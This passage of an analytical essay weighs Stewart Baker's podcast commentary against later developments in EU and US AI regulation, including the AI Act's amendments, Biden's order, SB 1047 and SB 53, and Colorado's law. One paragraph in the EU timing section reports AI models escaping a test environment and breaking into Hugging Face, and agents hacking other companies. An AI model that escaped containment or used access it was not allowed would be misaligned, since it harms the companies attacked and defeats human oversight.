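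Purchasing-power parity avoids this problem by adjusting for what money buys in each place. On that measure, EU output was roughly 95% of American output in both years. The American economy still grew faster after inflation, by a little under 30% between 2008 and 2022, compared with about 15% for the EU. This was partly because the American population grew by about 10% and the EU's by only about 2%.

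These figures can't isolate the effect of technology rules. The GDPR applied only from 2018, when ten of Baker's fifteen years had already passed, and the AI Act didn't exist yet. Over the same period, Europe went through a debt crisis and then an energy shock after Russia invaded Ukraine. To measure the effect of the rules, an economist would need to compare similar companies or industries that did and didn't have to follow them.

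Better support for Baker's view came from a report on competitiveness that Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, published for the Commission in September 2024. He blamed Europe's weak technology sector for much of its productivity gap with the United States, and criticised the burden of EU digital rules. However, he also blamed fragmented markets and a shortage of investment, which lighter AI rules wouldn't fix.

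### Timing

There is good evidence that the EU legislated too early. The law firm Bird & Bird counts the tiered rules for foundation models among the "genuinely new" items that negotiators added in the final stages. Google had warned against "hasty and substantive changes" in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), though it had an interest in avoiding the extra rules. The EU has since had to amend the law.

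The amending regulation is the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Commission proposed the wider package in November 2025 and the AI amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin (2026) describes them as the first formal amendments to the Act, meant partly to deal with "acknowledged implementation challenges". The biggest change delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems.

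| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

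This supports Baker's general claim, but it's the opposite of what his May 2023 account would suggest. He thought the original plan for high-risk AI was coherent and the additions after ChatGPT were improvised, yet the EU later postponed the high-risk duties, while the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule.

Enforcement of those duties has been real but modest. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But its evaluation unit has only 36 staff (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).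 Member states have also been slow. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission about their single contact points, which were due in August 2025 (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

Events in 2026 also gave the Act's defenders a better argument than they had in 2023. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an AI platform. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. By October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies, according to a Euronews report described in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

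Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents, so its drafting may still prove a problem. But if the EU had waited for the technology to settle, it would have had no AI law to apply to them. This is awkward for Baker, who worries about catastrophic risk, because the late additions he dismissed as improvisation included the Act's rules on it.

### Protectionism

Baker suspected the EU of protectionism partly because of its other laws. In May 2023 Adam Candeub said that the EU had chosen 19 large companies for the strictest duties under its online content rules, and only one was European. That October Shenk said Europe wouldn't mind putting social media companies out of business, because social media was an American industry. Jeffery Atik made the accusation most directly, saying in January 2024 that the EU was misusing regulation to protect its failing technology sector.

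The plan to regulate foundation models in tiers would also have mainly affected "leading – mostly non-European – AI providers", according to Taylor Wessing (2023). France and Germany then objected when the rules threatened their own companies, which makes it look as if they were happy to regulate only American ones.

Any strict rule for leading models, even a neutral one, would affect American companies most, because they make most of those models. The Act's duties don't depend on a company's nationality, and its high-risk rules apply to a German manufacturer as much as to an American one. Many of Europe's largest companies signed the open letter because they expected the Act to hurt them. In the Stanford study that Baker cited, one of the lowest scores went to a German model. If the drafters meant to protect European industry, they did it badly. The evidence shows that the burden was uneven,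 but not that the drafters intended it to be.

### Influence abroad

The Act's rules could spread beyond Europe if companies applied them everywhere or other governments copied them. In November 2023 Baker had some evidence that companies would not apply European rules everywhere. Meta was offering an ad-free subscription only in Europe, and the video site Rumble had left France rather than obey an order to remove Russian state channels. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU its next models that could handle images as well as text, citing unpredictable regulation there.

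Most other large developers have cooperated. The Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. Signing shows that the signers considered the European market too large to ignore, but it doesn't prove that any of them changed what they do outside Europe.

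Baker and Shenk's idea of adding European restrictions afterwards also works better for products than for models. A company can switch off a feature in France, but it usually trains a model once and sells it everywhere. If it tests that model for systemic risks to satisfy the AI Office, customers in other countries benefit from the same tests. Likewise, anyone in the world can read a summary of the training data.

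Baker's prediction has held up better with governments. Despite the EU's lobbying, the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations adopted guidelines in early 2024 that DW describes as "voluntary and light-touch". In 2025 Japan passed an AI law with no fines.

Some countries have borrowed more from the Act. South Korea, one of the countries the EU had lobbied, passed a law with special duties for "high-impact" AI. The law took effect in January 2026, but its maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000). Vietnam and Kazakhstan have also passed laws that sort AI by risk, and Brazil's Senate approved a similar bill in December 2024. These measures copy parts of the Act's structure, but the Act is far from matching the GDPR's influence. The EU's decision to postpone its high-risk rules also gives other governments a reason to wait before copying them.

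## 2023 to 2026: the Biden order and state rules

Congress has never passed a general AI law like the EU's. In 2023 the podcast's panels discussed several plans for one, then Biden's executive order, and then the rules that cities and states were writing.

### Washington in 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate committee for a new agency to license the most capable AI models, along with safety standards and outside audits. In his notes for The Cyberlaw Podcast a week later, Baker teased Altman for a "relentless embrace of regulation" and compared him to "another Sam" who had courted Washington the same way, presumably Sam Bankman-Fried of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Chinny Sharma was kinder, and thought Altman had done the opposite of everything Mark Zuckerberg did when he testified.

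The panels' more serious objection was that big companies tend to ask for rules they can easily meet. When Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, published his own proposals later that month, Jeffery Atik and Richard Stiennon pointed out that Microsoft could master the process he wanted "pretty easily". A start-up might struggle to do the same. Altman, who had been the best-known advocate of licensing, told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says that Trump's AI order of 2 June 2026 disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", but argues that the order sets up much of what a mandatory system would need.

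In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, promised a bipartisan programme of AI regulation within months. Jordan Schneider admired the plan and Baker doubted it. By late July Atik was calling Schumer's AI amendments to the annual defence bill overhyped, and in October the panel discussed how badly the Senate was splitting over AI regulation. Schumer's group published a "roadmap" in May 2024 that recommended research spending and left the lawmaking to committees. No general law followed, so Baker's doubts were justified.

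The White House got quicker results by asking companies for promises. On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to test their models before release, guard them against theft and develop ways to label AI-generated content. Gus Hurwitz and Baker thought some of these promises were empty, but Baker didn't specify which in his notes. Jennifer Wang and colleagues later scored 16 companies that had made the promises by 2024, based on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average was 53% overall, but only 17% for protecting models from theft. Companies have reasons to keep their security measures secret, so the 17% average may understate what they do.

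### What the Biden order required

Most of the Biden order consisted of instructions to federal agencies. Brookings' *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises* lists eight guiding principles, including safety, privacy, and equity and civil rights. The blogger thezvi read the whole text and concluded in *On the Executive Order* that it "mostly demands a lot of reports", nearly all of them from within the government.

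One part of the order applied directly to AI companies. Any company using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model had to tell the government about the training, its security measures, who held the finished model and the model's safety test results. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

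The order required companies to share their test results, but they could release a model whatever the results were. Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears of another Donald Trump presidency* slightly overstates this by describing the order as requiring safety audits. The threshold was also well above the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations that outside estimates give for training GPT-4, the best-known model of the time.

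The Cyberlaw Podcast's panels changed their minds about the order as they learned what was in it. On 24 October, before Biden signed it, Chessie Lockhart expected it to focus on government purchases. Baker saw some symbolic value in such measures but found it "hard to see them having much bite", since the government bought so little AI. The order Biden signed was broader. On 31 October Baker wrote that it "may or may not" have an impact on the field. A week later, after Jim Dempsey had gone through the details, Baker called the order "surprisingly regulatory" and expected a flood of detailed rules and near-rules for the rest of Biden's term.

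The order did produce a flood of agency work, but most of it was guidance. By October 2024, according to the White House, agencies had completed more than 100 of the order's tasks. A month later the Foundation for American Innovation's *America is Sleepwalking Into a Permanent DEI Bureaucracy That Regulates AI* (2024), which is hostile to the administration's approach, still described the order as introducing almost no regulations "save a modest reporting requirement". At least for private companies, Baker's first guess about the order's effect was more accurate than his second.

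Dempsey's defence of the budget office's guidance has also held up well. The final version, from March 2024, required agencies to test any AI that affected people's rights or safety, and to stop using tools that did not meet its standards. Trump's budget office replaced it in April 2025 but still required testing and impact assessments for high-impact uses. Trump then used federal purchasing for his own campaign against "woke AI", so both administrations evidently thought that what the government buys was worth controlling.

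### The Defense Production Act

The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation. Presidents mostly use it to move government orders to the front of a manufacturer's queue or to finance the production of scarce goods. On 30 January 2024 Baker and Sultan Meghji described what Baker called "a very plausible Republican plan" to attack the order by arguing that the act "simply doesn't authorize what the order calls for".

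Baker's notes in The Cyberlaw Podcast leave out the reasoning, but it isn't hard to reconstruct. Congress passed the act so that American industry could produce what the country's defence needs. Biden was using it to make companies report indefinitely on the safety of commercial products that the military hadn't ordered. If the act allows that, a president could use it to supervise almost any industry whose products might have a military use. Courts have become reluctant to read such broad powers into old statutes that don't clearly grant them.

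The government's answer was section 705 of the act, which lets the president require reports and obtain information needed to administer the act. The section expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence, and the Commerce Department has used it for decades to conduct compulsory industry surveys. The military increasingly relies on AI, so officials could argue that they need to know which companies can build advanced models and whether those models are secure and reliable. Commerce relied on section 705 when it proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 that would require quarterly reports.

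This answer seems strong for basic facts, such as who is training large models and how well they protect them. It is weaker for safety-test results, and weaker still for a duty with no end date, which looks more like supervision than a survey. The government's legal position was also weakening. A week before Baker and Meghji's discussion, Adam Hickey had predicted that the Supreme Court would make it much harder for agencies to stretch existing laws to cover new problems. The Court did so in June 2024, when it ended judicial deference to agencies' reasonable interpretations of ambiguous statutes. But section 705 expressly gives the president discretion, so the government might still have won.

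No court decided the question. Commerce had not finalised its rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Even a defeat in court would have left most of the order in force, because a president doesn't need the Defense Production Act to instruct federal agencies.

The order told agencies to guard against biased algorithms in hiring, housing and public benefits, but Baker never makes the quota argument in his notes on it. In his late May 2024 post at The Volokh Conspiracy, he wrote that the Biden administration was "pursuing multiple anti-bias initiatives" and that many measures of this kind would drive companies towards quotas, but he did not name the order.

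### New York City's hiring law

New York City began enforcing a law on automated hiring tools on 5 July 2023. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor check it every year, tell applicants about it, and publish how often it selects people of each sex and race, with the ratios between groups. Six days later, Baker described the law as requiring companies "to disclose all the evidence needed to sue them for discrimination".

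He had a point. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even with a very low one. But a company whose ratio fell below the federal four-fifths guideline would have to publish it, and any rejected applicant could take that figure to a lawyer.

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule a human decision. A company can therefore decide for itself that its recruiters still make the decisions and that it has nothing to publish. On 30 January 2024 Mark MacCarthy, usually the panel's defender of regulation, reported that New York employers seemed to have avoided the rules this way.

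Research published that month supported him. A team from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices to applicants. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer that considers itself exempt doesn't have to say so.

The city did little to find out. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the responsible agency had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. Fines start at up to $500 and rise to $1,500 for each later violation, so a company with a bad ratio may well prefer risking a fine to publishing evidence that could be used to sue it. Baker correctly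 identified what employers would dislike about the law, but there is little sign that it has cost them much.

### California's automated-decision rules

California's privacy agency published draft rules on automated decisions in November 2023. On 5 December Baker and Jane Bambauer complained that the draft appeared to require public notices whenever a company used a spreadsheet containing personal data to make a business decision. Baker called the rules a "toxic fount" of unexpected liability for technology companies, the worst since a 2008 Illinois law on fingerprints and face scans.

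The draft was broad enough to cover spreadsheets, because it included software that merely helped a person decide. But it required notices to affected people only for listed uses, such as decisions about jobs, loans and housing.

The comparison with Illinois is weaker. The Illinois law became expensive because individuals can sue under it for at least $1,000 per violation, and lawyers combined their claims into large class actions. California's privacy law lets individuals sue over certain data breaches but leaves other violations to the state. A company that broke the automated-decision rules could be fined, but the violation alone would not give millions of people a claim for damages.

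Critics kept pressing the agency to narrow its proposal. The International Center for Law & Economics asked it to concentrate on "truly consequential uses" of the technology. The final rules, which the agency's board adopted in July 2025, largely do that. They cover only technology that replaces or nearly replaces human judgement, and they exempt spreadsheets that don't. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply. Baker and Bambauer's main complaint was fair when they made it, but the agency has since addressed it.

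### The Sacramento effect

Baker worried about California partly because of the Sacramento effect. In October 2023 he wrote that Governor Gavin Newsom, whom many people expected to run for president, had been able to "milk" it by signing laws that the rest of the country more or less had to follow. His example was the Delete Act, which lets Californians use a single request to tell every registered data broker to erase their information. Dempsey thought the law would hurt the brokers and help Google and Amazon, which collect data directly from their customers. A week later Lockhart pointed out that state laws of this kind were flawed because many brokers weren't registering.

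The Delete Act turned out to be a poor example. California opened its deletion system in January 2026, but only state residents can use it, and a broker can erase their records while keeping everyone else's. Rules about how a company builds an AI model are harder to confine to one state, because the company usually sells the same model everywhere. By May 2024 Baker was making this argument about AI, warning conservative legislators that if they did nothing, their constituents would be "governed by algorithms written to blue-state regulatory standards". He urged them to pass their own state laws.

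### SB 1047

SB 1047 was the most ambitious attempt to use California's position in this way, and Baker seems never to have publicly supported or opposed it. The weekly show ended two months after Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, and most of the debate came later. The state Senate passed it in May 2024 and the Assembly in late August. The Cyberlaw Podcast's episode directory lists two later interviews, neither of them about the bill. Baker's posts from May and June 2024 criticise a federal privacy bill and, in one case, a new Colorado law.

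The bill targeted the same large models as the Biden order. Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* quotes its original definition, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and others expected to perform about as well. Legislators later dropped the second category and added a minimum training cost of $100 million.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. The developer could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and let the attorney general sue developers whose violations caused harm.

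More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, according to Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, when a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He was open to a state acting alone, writing in his veto message that "a California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

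Baker's opinion of SB 1047 can only be inferred, and his stated views point both ways. He took catastrophic risk seriously. In June 2023 he found investor Marc Andreessen's case against AI regulation persuasive until Andreessen claimed that good people could use AI to stop bad people from misusing it. Baker replied that "it doesn't work that way", since more encryption hadn't stopped the crimes that encryption made possible. SB 1047 also had no rules on bias, so his usual objection didn't apply.

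But he disliked one state setting standards for the whole country, and he was unconvinced by the Gladstone report's proposals, which also relied on computing power. In December 2023 he had complained that governments seemed more interested in guarding against AI's users than in protecting them. He might have opposed the bill even if he approved of its purpose.

### SB 53 and compute thresholds

Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. In *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), he discussed the lessons he had taken from the first attempt. The new law mostly requires openness. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. They don't have to build in a shutdown mechanism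 or hire outside auditors, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

Other states have followed California. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, New York's governor signed an AI law in December 2025 after having it rewritten to resemble California's, and Illinois legislators passed a bill on the most advanced models in 2026. This is the best evidence for Baker's view that California can set AI policy for other states, although these states chose to copy its law.

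SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but a fixed threshold can miss some of the most capable models because developers have learned to get more out of the same computing power. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer operations than that. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 therefore also applies to SB 53, which he signed. SB 53 does require a state department to review its definitions every year, starting in 2027.

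### Colorado

Colorado passed its AI Act in May 2024, a month after the weekly show ended. The act required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions such as hiring and lending. Baker added a note to his late May post, calling Colorado the first state to impose "stealth quotas". He acknowledged that the act's phrase "unlawful differential treatment or impact" might refer only to deliberate discrimination, but thought courts would probably read it to include disparate impact.

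He missed some of his best evidence, which was that the act's definition of discrimination made an exception for using AI to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Like the federal privacy bill he was attacking in the same post, the act pressed companies to avoid gaps between groups and gave some protection to those that used race or sex to close them. But the word "unlawful" in the definition suggests that employers would have kept the defences they have under existing law.

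No court will settle this, because the act never took effect. Colorado postponed it from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department then challenged it in court, and the state replaced it on 14 May 2026, before any ruling. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the remaining rules mainly cover documentation, notices and consumer rights when software materially influences an important decision. The new law is due to take effect in January 2027.

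### The federal effort to override state laws

Republicans in Washington have been trying to override state AI laws since 2025. They first proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2025).

Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The order singled out Colorado, as Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) notes, and warned that the state's law might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. That warning is very close to Baker's quota argument. However, Cooley's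 *Showdown* points out that the order does not override any state law. A president generally needs an act of Congress to do that.

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

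The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and it is still in committee. It would create federal rules on catastrophic risk from the most advanced models and stop states from adding their own duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 covers some of the same subjects. States could still regulate companies that use AI, so the bill would leave most rules on hiring software in place.

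Even that limit on the states may not survive. On 19 November Trahan published an outline calling for "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state rules but leave more protective ones in force. Trahan's version is more likely to pass once Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. If it does, California could still adopt stricter rules than the federal ones.
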